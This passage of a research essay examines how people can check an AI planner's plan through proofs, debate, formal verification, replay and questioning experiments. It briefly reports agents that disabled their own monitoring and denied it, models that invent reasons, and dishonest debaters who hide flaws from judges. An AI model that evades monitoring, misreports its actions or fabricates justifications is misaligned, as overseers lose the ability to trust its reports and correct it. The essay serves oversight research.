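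These runs don't test the theorems, because Haiku and the other questioners chose their own questions, with no prescribed checks or evidence score. This is closer to how most reviewers would question a plan, but the theorems' guarantees don't apply to it.

### Why a plan is harder to sample than a proof

If one step in a 40-step plan is bad, a reviewer who checks k steps at random finds it with probability k/40, so ten checks give a 25% chance. The fault in the hospital's plan is harder to find because it lies in the order of two steps. Forty steps make 780 pairs, so checking ten random pairs would find it about 1.3% of the time.

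Sum-check does much better because, under its encoding, a false total forces the prover to give a formula that is wrong at nearly every point, so checking a single random point usually exposes the lie. The PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs") extends this to every problem in NP. A prover can rewrite any certificate so that the verifier has a good chance of catching a false claim by reading only a fixed number of randomly chosen places, however long the certificate is. But the rewriting needs exact rules for what makes a certificate valid, and there are no such rules for a plan in ordinary language.

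Many steps also depend on human judgment or on facts about the world. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, represent these as an oracle, which answers questions without showing its reasoning. The proof that IP = PSPACE doesn't carry over to computations that consult an oracle. If the result depends on every answer from the oracle being right, the verifier may have to check them all. Chen and colleagues show that spot-checks work when the result is robust, meaning it would stay the same if a small share of the answers were wrong.

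The hospital's plan is fragile in this sense because one badly timed deletion can ruin it. Keeping the old backups for another month would make the plan more robust, so a random sample of its steps would be better evidence that it is safe.

Formal proofs also need a claim that is definitely true or false, and "this plan is good" often isn't one. Zhang and colleagues exclude preferences and contested judgments from their guarantees for this reason. A verifier could settle whether any step deletes data before the new copy is tested, but not whether the benefit is worth a weekend of disruption, which is a matter of judgment.

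### Flaws that nobody can locate

A reviewer who can't find the bad step by chance might let a second AI look for it. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues show in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) that the judge may need to read very little. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with about a million elementary steps, the judge reads 23 bits, most of which give the location of the disputed step. The judge also hardly needs to make random choices, because the opponent has a reason to point directly to the error.

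*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) likewise looks for protocols that consult human judgment as rarely as possible. Zhang and colleagues point out that formal work on debate generally treats the human judge's answers as correct by definition, so it can't show what happens when the judge misreads the one step that matters.

Debate also needs an opponent who can find the flaw, and sometimes nobody can. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims that each interval contains none. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, so one of these claims must be false. But finding out which one would mean factoring the number,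 and no known method does that quickly. Whichever interval the honest debater challenges, the dishonest one splits it again. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose without prompting in earlier debate experiments. A planner could do something similar by justifying a doubtful plan with hundreds of plausible small claims.

Their remedy, prover-estimator debate, does not require the honest side to find the flaw. The prover breaks its claim into parts, and the estimator gives a probability that each part is true. The prover must then choose a part whose estimate it disputes and say whether that estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part until the pieces are small enough for a human to judge. The prover's reward depends on how wrong the estimate was, provided the prover named the right direction.

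Suppose one part in 100 is false and nobody knows which. The estimator gives each part a 99% chance of being true. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only one percentage point and the prover gains almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, avoid being beaten by any dishonest prover, using computing effort comparable to the prover's. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original main theorem.

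The drawback is that some true claims fail. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, in which small doubts about the parts cause only small doubt about the whole. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. A plan that needs all 40 steps to work is much less stable, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 40% doubt about the plan. A reviewer who applies this standard would reject some sound plans or ask for more evidence, just as a code reviewer who can't find a bug may still ask for more tests.

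### Proofs that need no questions

Sometimes the planner can supply a certificate so complete that reviewers don't need to ask questions. One example is a formal proof, because a program called a proof assistant can check every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes even an unreliable AI safe to use as a prover. If the AI writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the AI has to try again. People need to trust only the checker, a small program that has itself been verified.

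Such certificates used to take experts years to write. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented a 13-million-line, computer-checked proof of the theorem, which its Claude model had written in 11 days. Andrew Wiles's original proof filled 129 pages, and mathematicians needed months to verify it.

A month later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to the title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). Nobody will read that many lines, but nobody has to, because the checker establishes that the proofs are valid. Questioning Claude about them would add nothing to that result.

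The proof checker's verdict covers only the property that somebody wrote down. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors only at 239 specified entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of one kind of computer and operating system. A program with such a proof could still compute the wrong answer. A hospital could likewise demand a proof that its plan never deletes data before the new copy passes a test, and no reviewer would then have to ask about steps 23 and 31. But somebody would first have to think of that requirement, because the proof checker can't detect that it is missing.

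## Asking the planner or simulating the plan independently

Few plans come with a formal proof, so a reviewer usually has to learn about a plan's consequences by asking the planner or by trying the plan out on a model that the planner did not write and can't influence. The planner's answers are testimony and depend on its knowledge and honesty. The model might be a computer simulation, a rehearsal on spare equipment, or a solver, which is a program that searches for the best plan under stated constraints.

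Suppose the reviewer of the hospital's plan asks whether the backups are safe. The planner answers that the risk is very low because the copying software detects errors. That might be true, or it might be a guess, or a reason the planner made up to defend an order of steps it had already chosen. The reviewer can't tell which from the answer alone.

The hospital's staff could do a dry run by putting a thousand old records on spare storage, backing them up and carrying out all 40 steps. If every file copies cleanly, the run ends with a thousand good records and the plan looks fine. To expose the fault, someone has to damage a few files on purpose after the copying. Step 31 then reports the damage, but step 23 has already deleted the backup, so those records can't be recovered. Staff could also find the fault without thinking of damaged files if, after each step, they counted the copies known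 to be good, because the count would fall to zero at step 23.

### Turning "why not?" into a second plan

Researchers in explainable planning can answer questions about a plan with another plan. To find out what people want to know, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues showed 15 people plans in three scenarios and collected 168 questions (*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, 2021). Of these, 157 were "why" questions, which Fox and colleagues had already singled out as important in 2017. About 90% of the questions were contrastive, asking why the plan did one thing rather than another. The most common kind, with 75 questions, asked why an action was in the plan. Only ten asked why one action came before or after another, the question that would expose the hospital's fault.

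Krarup and colleagues built a system that answers such questions as follows:

1. The user picks a question from a menu, such as why the plan deletes the old backups before the test and not after it.
2. The system turns the alternative into a constraint: the deletion must come after the test.
3. The original planning program solves the problem again with this constraint.
4. A separate program checks the new plan against the original rules, and the user sees the two plans side by side, with their differences and costs.

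The user can then add another constraint to either plan. An earlier design in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) arranged the results as a tree of alternatives. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends the method to plans that mix separate actions with continuously changing quantities, such as a battery's charge.

A reviewer who gets a second plan can see what the alternative involves instead of trusting someone's account of it. The second plan may also be better than the first. Krarup and colleagues generated random questions about standard planning problems, and on the harder problems many of the resulting plans were better than the originals, including one that was a third shorter. The planning program had not found the best plan the first time, and the constraint added by the question happened to steer its search away from poor options.

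The program found no second plan for 86 of the 840 random questions within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems and six minutes for one. In these cases, the user doesn't know whether the alternative is impossible or the program just needed more time.

Krarup and colleagues also had 20 people use the system to understand a plan for a warehouse. All of them could ask questions and see the new plans, but only half saw the differences and costs highlighted. The median rating of the explanations was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. The study did not measure whether participants judged the plan correctly, and it had no group that couldn't ask questions, so it is better evidence about how to present plans than about whether questioning helps.

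A more fundamental limit of the method is that both plans come from the same model of the world. Krarup and colleagues assume that the user and the planner have largely the same model of what actions do and differ mainly in their constraints and preferences. If the hospital's model doesn't include file corruption, deleting the backups after the test would appear only to occupy the old storage for longer, so the comparison would make the dangerous order, deleting them before the test, look sensible.

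### Language models as translators for solvers

Choosing questions from a menu is restrictive, so several teams have put a large language model between the user and the solver. In OptiGuide (*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization*, 2023), the language model turns a what-if question into a change to the solver's input and reruns the solver. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) reports on Microsoft's use of this approach to decide which servers go to which data centres. If an employee asks what it would cost to install some servers a week earlier, the language model writes the constraint, the solver computes a new plan, and the language model describes the difference.

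The system answered about 90% of test questions correctly, and Microsoft estimates that it cut the time staff spent investigating such decisions by around 23%. Nobody reported whether the decisions got better. The errors are hard to notice, because a solver given a mistranslated question returns a correct answer to a question the user didn't ask. Even accurate translation software can struggle with vague wording. Simchi-Levi and colleagues give the example of asking whether a factory could be used "better", which might mean at lower cost or with higher output.

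Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, tested whether free conversation helps people more than a menu of fixed questions. They asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon from 19 possible goals, many of which clashed. Each goal was worth a number of points that only the participant knew, and the best possible plan scored 27. One group chose from the menu and read template answers, while the other typed questions to a language model or clicked on ones it suggested. Both groups could ask why a goal was missing or what they would have to give up to include it. An algorithm found the answer by computing the smallest sets of goals that can't all be met.

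The conversation group averaged 20.8 points and the menu group 20.5, not a reliable difference, but the conversation group rated their tool as significantly more helpful. Participants in that group who asked more questions also scored higher, though keener participants may have both asked more and planned better. The experiment had no group without explanations because an earlier study had found that explanations of this kind worked better than none. Together, the two studies suggest that people plan better because of the solver's information, and that the conversational form mostly makes it more pleasant to get. Participants were also building a plan to suit themselves, which is easier to score than finding a fault in somebody else's.

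In a pilot, Fouilhé and colleagues found that people struggled to think of questions. In the main study, the system had suggested 62% of the questions the conversation group asked.

A solver can also guard against invented reasons. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) used a program that plans which courses a student takes each semester. They gave a language model the plan and all the data, then asked it why a programming course was not in semester 3. It answered that this would break the prerequisites of later courses, but semester 3 would have been just as good. The model had accepted the question's assumption that there must be a reason and made one up.

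Lera-Leri and colleagues' method adds the user's alternative to the problem, along with the condition that the plan must be at least as good as the original. If the solver finds such a plan, the system reports that the alternative is equally good. If not, the solver extracts a minimal set of conflicting constraints, in which removing any one resolves the conflict, and a language model explains them. On average, its explanations of course plans mentioned 64% of these constraints when it received them as a plain list and 84% when it received a graph of how they were connected. Lera-Leri and colleagues have not yet tested the explanations on users.

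### Replaying an agent's run

Solvers need a mathematical model of the problem, which is rarely available when an AI agent works with ordinary software. An alternative is counterfactual replay, which means restoring the software to its state before some step, changing that step, and letting the agent continue.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used replay to test whether AI models can diagnose an agent's failures. The agents worked in a simulated back office of an online shop, where they paid refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock levels. The researchers collected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, in which the agent usually failed again when restarted. Each of 13 models read every run, named one step in it and proposed one replacement action. The researchers then restored the shop to its state before that step, carried out the replacement and let the original agent finish the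 task five times.

They also ran a placebo that repeated the agent's original action at the same step. Without it, they would have credited models with successes that were due to luck. When they restarted runs at a random step and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 28% of the time.

The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over the placebo, and the lowest-scoring by 32. The sample of 62 failures was too small to reliably distinguish any two models. In one run, the agent's only mistake was a missing or incomplete email to a customer. Nine models proposed a corrected email, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five attempts. Another model instead changed the amount of the final refund, and the agent failed all five attempts, although it had succeeded in three of five with the original amount. Someone reading the two diagnoses might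 have found either convincing.

Asking several models and taking the majority answer is a weaker check. Across the 13 models, how often a model picked the same step as most others correlated only moderately (0.43) with how well its corrections worked.

Approving a plan also differs from diagnosing a known failure, because the reviewer doesn't know in advance whether anything is wrong. Canale and Soulis therefore had five models watch runs as they unfolded, some heading for success and some for failure, with one chance to replace an action before it took irreversible effect. GPT-6.1 Sol improved the success rate by 45 points when it diagnosed failures afterwards, but by only 31 points when it watched the same runs live. Three other models did about equally well in both roles. So a model that explains a past failure well might not have caught it in time.

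### How far to trust the planner's word

A reviewer could save the effort of replaying the plan or re-solving the problem by trusting the planner's answers. The risk depends on the question. The planner can answer whether step 23 comes before step 31 just by reading its own plan, and the reviewer can check the answer in seconds. Questions about the outside world or about the planner's past actions, reasons or future behaviour are harder to answer and to check.

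Some models often guess when they don't know a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often models gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that they didn't know, as a share of the questions they failed to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The questions tested general knowledge and weren't about plans, but a planner that has to say how some copying software behaves is in much the same position. Given this spread, a reviewer can realistically expect "I don't know" from only some planners.

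Agents can also give false accounts of what they have done. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that one agent had weakened its safety monitoring and then denied it. The record of an agent's past actions is a better source than the agent's own account. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, organise an agent's files and logs into a graph that links every item to its source. In most of their tests, AI monitors that used the graph were better than monitors that read the original material at finding decisions a user should check and the evidence for them.

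There is no record of what a planner will do next. The reviewer can ask what it would do if the new copy turned out to be incomplete, but Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that language models predict their own behaviour badly. They measured how often models did things such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, lying or breaking a rule, and how this varied between situations. They then compared several ways of predicting the variation, using a correlation where 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 a useless one.

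| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's report about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's view of "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' reports about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
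| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Models' answers about themselves were no more accurate than their answers about AI agents in general. Given only a description, models also estimated their own rate of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. Leading models did not do detectably better than small ones. A planner's statement that it will restore the records from a backup is therefore mostly evidence of what AI systems are generally supposed to do.

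A good explanation of past behaviour should at least help somebody predict what the system will do in a changed situation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) notes that an explanation can leave predictions no better or make them worse. Reading a model's internal activity may also fail to help. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a model's conversation and asked whether a given change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. The agent did no better with any of three tools for interpreting the model's internal activity than with the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on the results of such changes. These models got better at predicting their own behaviour in new cases, but training them to explain it had mixed results.

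### What a simulation can miss

An independent model can also be wrong, most obviously by leaving something out. Simchi-Levi and colleagues warn that missing data can make a planning tool useless. They also note that adequate tools do not yet exist for checking a complete mathematical model written by an AI. If the planner writes the simulator as well as the plan, the reviewer is still relying on the planner's testimony, but in a form that looks more objective.

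A simulator from another supplier may still share the planner's errors. Suppose the hospital's inventory lists a nightly copy of all records at a second site, but somebody cancelled that service last year. The planner and the simulator both read the inventory and report that the records are recoverable. If the planner misses a certain kind of fault 20% of the time and the simulator misses it 30% of the time, both will miss it only 6% of the time when their errors are independent. When their errors have the same cause, both may miss it as much as 20% of the time, and at that limit the simulator offers reassurance without catching any fault the planner missed. Staff would discover the mistake in the inventory if they held a rehearsal and tried to restore a file from the second site.

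Rehearsals can also mislead, because their conditions differ from those of the actual job. Blandfort and Pawar watched models in newly written scenarios that resembled the real tests. Behaviour in these scenarios had a correlation of only 0.14 with behaviour in the tests, lower than some of the ways of asking the models directly. The exception was a set of tests in which agents might act against their users' interests, where the correlation was 0.56. A reviewer who wants to know how a planner will react to a failed copy therefore needs a rehearsal very close to the actual job.

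A simulator's small inaccuracies compound over a long plan. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all 40 steps of a plan right only about 67% of the time. Simulation can also miss rare events. If files become corrupted on one weekend in 20, there is a 77% chance that five simulated weekends will show no corruption, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes 59 simulated weekends.

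Running that many rehearsals can take a lot of computing. Canale and Soulis mostly used small models as their agents because a leading model would have needed ten to a hundred times as much computing for each replay. Replay also requires a system that can return to its exact earlier state, which is easy in a simulated shop but impossible for a hospital that has deleted its only backups.

### Letting the planner suggest what to test

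Testing takes much less work if the reviewer already knows what to look for. The reviewer may need fifty-nine random weekends to see corruption by chance, but only one if staff damage a file deliberately. The planner can help here even if its answers are unreliable. The reviewer could ask it for ten ways the move might lose records, then try each one in the dry run. This is less risky than asking whether the backups are safe, because a bad suggestion wastes only one run, while a false reassurance might lead to the loss of the records.

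Karvonen and colleagues use this division of labour to study language models. One AI notices a strange behaviour, guesses at its causes, and tests the guesses by editing the prompt and collecting new responses. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of random-number code and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The investigating AI guessed that the names "max" and "min" in the code had caused the error. When it changed the names to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. An investigation involves 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about one or two dollars. The measured results are valid even if the investigator's guesses are poor, but a weak investigator may never think of the real cause.

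The main risk in plan review is that a planner that overlooked file corruption when it wrote the plan may overlook it again when it lists the dangers, or may leave it out on purpose to get the plan approved. The reviewer should also get suggestions from other models and the hospital's own technicians, and should always include some standard tests, such as damaging a file.

The reviewer can also ask what would have to be true for a different plan to be best. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026) develops a method for computing such answers. In its example, a district has no facility but would have got one if its population were 10% higher. For the hospital, suppose that keeping the old backups until after the test costs $2,000 and that losing the records would cost $5 million. Deleting the backups early is then the better choice only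 if the chance of a bad copy is below 0.04%, or one in 2,500. The reviewer can ask the technicians how often a large copy goes wrong and compare the answer with that number, instead of relying on the planner's opinion that the risk is "very low".

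## Experiments in which people question an AI before judging its answer

A reviewer who can't test a plan independently may have only the planner's own answers to rely on. Researchers in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them, have run experiments on this situation since 2022. Typically, a person questions an AI about a problem and then decides on the answer. Most of the problems are quiz questions with two possible answers, which are much simpler than a 40-step plan but let the experimenters count mistakes.

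### Consultancy, open consultancy and debate

In consultancy, a judge questions one AI that argues for one answer. The experimenters assign that answer, and it is wrong half the time. A judge who always believes the AI therefore scores 50%.

In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to argue for. This is closer to plan review, since a planner normally defends the plan it rates highest. It also sets a higher standard for questioning, because if the AI is right 75% of the time, a judge can score 75% by accepting every answer without asking anything.

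In debate, the judge hears two AIs argue opposing sides and, in some versions, can also question them. These experiments measure how often real judges make mistakes, which the theory of debate mostly leaves out.

### The first experiments

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022), people answered hard questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. Some were factual exam questions from the MMLU dataset, and others, from the QuALITY dataset, were about long texts that participants had limited time to read. On both datasets, people who chatted with the model did substantially better than the model alone or people alone.

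In later experiments, only the advisers could read the text, not the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, judges were right 84% of the time after debates between two people and 74% after consulting one person. With AI advisers, they were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancy, which is not a reliable difference. Dishonest human consultants often deceived the judges, but the AI models of the time argued badly for wrong answers.

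In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 drafts of each argument and used the most persuasive one. Human judges answered 60% of questions correctly with no adviser, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. In tests with AI judges, making a consultant more persuasive lowered the judge's accuracy, while making both debaters more persuasive raised it. A reviewer who can question only the planner is in the same position as a judge in consultancy, so a planner that gets better at arguing may become harder to judge.

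### Questioning an AI that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested open consultancy. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right for exactly three of each person's four. Participants first guessed alone and then questioned a version of GPT-3.5 for about seven minutes per question, without using the internet. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always, and they received tips from Bowman's experiment, such as restarting the conversation and asking again to expose inconsistencies.

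Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answer every time, and the difference between 71% and 75% is statistically significant.

Each participant had one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants answered it correctly. Coin flips would have got about 96 right, so people did worse than chance on these questions after the conversation. The overall score of 71% implies that participants also gave roughly 100 wrong answers to the 576 questions that the model got right. They would therefore have got about 30 more questions right by accepting all of the model's answers.

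That could still be worthwhile for a reviewer, because approving a bad plan usually does more harm than rejecting a good one. Participants went against the model on 38% of its wrong answers and about 18% of its right ones. In the earlier example, where one plan in ten is harmful, a reviewer who rejected harmful and good plans at these rates would earn about 1.1 per plan, compared with −1 for approving everything and 0 for rejecting everything. Reviewers would therefore do better by questioning, even though they would judge fewer plans correctly than if they approved them all.

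The conversations helped participants somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones. On average, a conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer being right by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. But questioning would also have made a planner with a bad plan more credible.

Half the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. This group scored 73% and the other group scored 69%, which is not a reliable difference. However, when the model's direct answer was wrong, the people who had read both arguments were right more often. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis, so the result needs to be replicated. The same group had slightly worse calibration, probably because the others had confidently deferred to the model, a strategy that scores well only when the model is usually right, as it was here.

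The hospital could show both arguments without a conversation by printing the strongest case against the plan next to the summary, where every reviewer would see it.

### How people caught wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people overcame a wrong answer. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, although it gave the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly. Another 12 involved slips, prior knowledge, an outside source or no useful information. In the other 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, combined what they learned from several questions, or both. Skilful questioning therefore seems to have exposed the wrong answer in about a fifth of the 192 cases.

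Looking for contradictions works only if the AI contradicts itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that this method would probably fail against a competent liar or a model whose false beliefs are consistent. For example, if the hospital's planner relies on an inventory that still lists a cancelled backup service, it will give every reviewer the same wrong answer however they phrase the question.

The researchers also had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's style of questioning on 72 new questions, where its normal accuracy was 75%. No participant's style raised this by the ten points needed for a bonus, but one raised it to 84.9%. That person had held unusually long conversations, which in effect prompted the model to reconsider its first answer. This improved the AI's answers without improving anyone's ability to judge them. Developers could get the same benefit by having a planner recheck its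 plan before it writes the summary.

### Why longer conversations went with wrong answers

Bowman's results had been more encouraging, so Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts. On the factual questions, people who ended up right took 4.5 turns on average, and those who ended up wrong took 5.6. In a second dataset from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In both datasets, people who took more than one turn were less likely to be right. There was no such pattern on the reading questions.

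One possible explanation is that long conversations mislead people by giving the model more chances to talk them out of a right answer. Another is selection, since people who already know the answer have little reason to ask the model anything, so long conversations are mostly about questions people find hard.

Selection could also explain why people and the model together score higher than either one alone. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, which gives them a score of 55%. The model scores 65% both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the others, they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 79%. That is 14 points higher than the model's score, even though the person detected no errors in its reasoning.

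Recchia and colleagues lean towards selection as the explanation. Their experiment offers some support, because they chose topics that few participants knew, and short conversations were not associated with higher accuracy. But nobody randomly assigned the number of turns, so we can't rule out from the transcripts that long conversations also harm judgment.

If selection is the main reason, Bowman's experiment mostly shows the value of combining what two parties know. Questioning would then help a reviewer who has information the planner lacks, such as a technician who remembers that the nightly backup service was cancelled. The experiment would be weaker evidence that cross-examination helps a reviewer who knows nothing the planner doesn't.

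### Research after reading a written answer

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues replaced the conversation with a fixed answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. They paid 106 freelancers to work on 48 questions each over several weeks. For each one, the freelancers read the answer, estimated the probability that it was right, researched it online for about 20 minutes without AI, and then gave a final probability. Half of them also received a list of questions to research, generated by GPT-4.

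The suggested questions didn't improve people's accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. A tool that suggests what to ask the planner could have the same weakness, especially if the planner itself writes the suggestions.

Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second wave of the study, where participants earned $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. A reviewer could make the same mistake by correctly confirming that the hospital's copying software detects errors, then concluding that the plan is safe.

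Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they scored 73% too. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answer, although two others did very badly. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answer first does harm, but the result suggests that hospitals should try having one technician list the dangers of a move before reading the planner's proposal.

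### One adviser or two

Most experiments since 2024 have tested whether a second AI helps. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, in 448 sessions with one GPT-4o adviser and 448 with two that disagreed. They could ask questions in both kinds of session. Accuracy went from 61% to 60% with one adviser and from 63% to 70% with two.

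Participants switched answers 75% of the time when the single adviser correctly opposed their first answer, and 51% of the time when their first answer was right and the adviser was wrong. Participants' confidence was also less well calibrated after consultancy than after debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a more capable adviser, Claude Opus 4.5. Its questions covered scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as bioprinting and mirror molecules. Among the 80 people who questioned one adviser, accuracy fell from 51% to 49%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Sixteen people corrected a wrong answer and 18 abandoned a right one.

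The 92 people who read a debate went from 41% to 58% correct, and their confidence rose from 58 to 68. Nineteen corrected a wrong answer and four abandoned a right one. This group happened to start below what guessing would give, so it had more room to improve, and the gap between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. The number of people who switched in each direction is stronger evidence for debate.

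| Experiment | Advisers | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | AI | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | AI | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI | 49% | 58% |

In every row, the experimenters made the single adviser defend the wrong answer half the time. A planner that chooses its own plan should be right more often than that, so a reviewer with one adviser would probably do better than the table shows. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with another method than with open consultancy by a leading model.

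*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy, but used AI models as judges. One model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle and defended its solution to a weaker model, which judged it. In debate, a critic could also agree or disagree with the solution. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from recognising wrong solutions.

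The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked its objections. In the other two pairings, the judge did much less checking when there was a critic. A single written critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. The hospital could therefore have a second AI write one critique of the plan and attach it to the summary.

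Replacing the human reviewer with a weaker AI model may not solve the problem. Carro and colleagues found that the accuracy of one such judge, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 84% to 77% after it questioned a consultant. After reading debates, its accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance, while GPT-5.2's rose from 85% to 90%.

### Conversation as persuasion

Research on political persuasion compares conversation with fixed text more directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Most participants chatted with an AI that tried to change their minds on a political issue, while some read a 200-word message written by the AI instead. On a 100-point scale of agreement, conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than its message did, a 41% larger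 effect. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%. These figures imply that the messages moved people about 7 points and the conversations a little over 10. A month later, more than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average, so they also contained much more material than the messages. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims mattered more than tailoring arguments to the person. Across different styles of persuasion, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, ten extra claims would account for the whole advantage of conversation over GPT-4o's message. A longer message might have been as persuasive as conversation, but the experiment didn't include one.

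Each question a reviewer asks gives the planner another chance to make claims in favour of the plan, and many of those claims may be false. The methods that made the AI more persuasive, such as telling it to pack in facts and evidence, also made its claims less accurate. Developers don't usually tell a planner to persuade its reviewer, but a planner trained to win approval could learn to do so.

When most plans are sound, persuasion can raise reviewers' accuracy without improving their judgment. Suppose 90 plans in 100 are sound, and reviewers who read a summary approve 70% of the sound plans and 70% of the faulty ones. They approve 63 sound plans and stop 3 faulty ones, so they are right 66% of the time. Now suppose conversation raises both approval rates to 80%. Reviewers then approve 72 sound plans and stop 2 faulty ones, so their accuracy rises to 74% even though they are no better at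 telling sound plans from faulty ones and let one more faulty plan through.

Political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, and Hackenburg's participants weren't trying to find faults, so reviewers may be harder to sway than the 41% suggests. But AI has become more persuasive since 2025. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including four world champion debaters, and found AI more persuasive.

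Narrow questions with easily checked answers give the planner less room to persuade than an open invitation to explain why the plan is safe.

### Comparisons that isolate questioning

Few of these experiments isolate the effect of questioning. Recchia's first study had no group that read the model's answer without asking anything, so its 71% can be compared only with a rule of accepting every answer. People who only read the answer might have done better or worse than that rule. Rahman's participants could ask questions whether they had one adviser or two. Carro's participants questioned the single adviser live but read the debates as finished transcripts. The debate readers improved more, but this can't be attributed to reading because they also heard from a second AI.

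Khan and colleagues came closest to giving judges the same information in both conditions. In one version of consultancy, human judges asked the consultant their own questions. In the other, they read a transcript in which GPT-4-Turbo had already questioned the consultant. Recchia and colleagues report that the results differed little between the two versions. In a preliminary test, Elasky and colleagues let an AI judge ask questions between rounds, found no significant effect on its accuracy, and dropped the feature.

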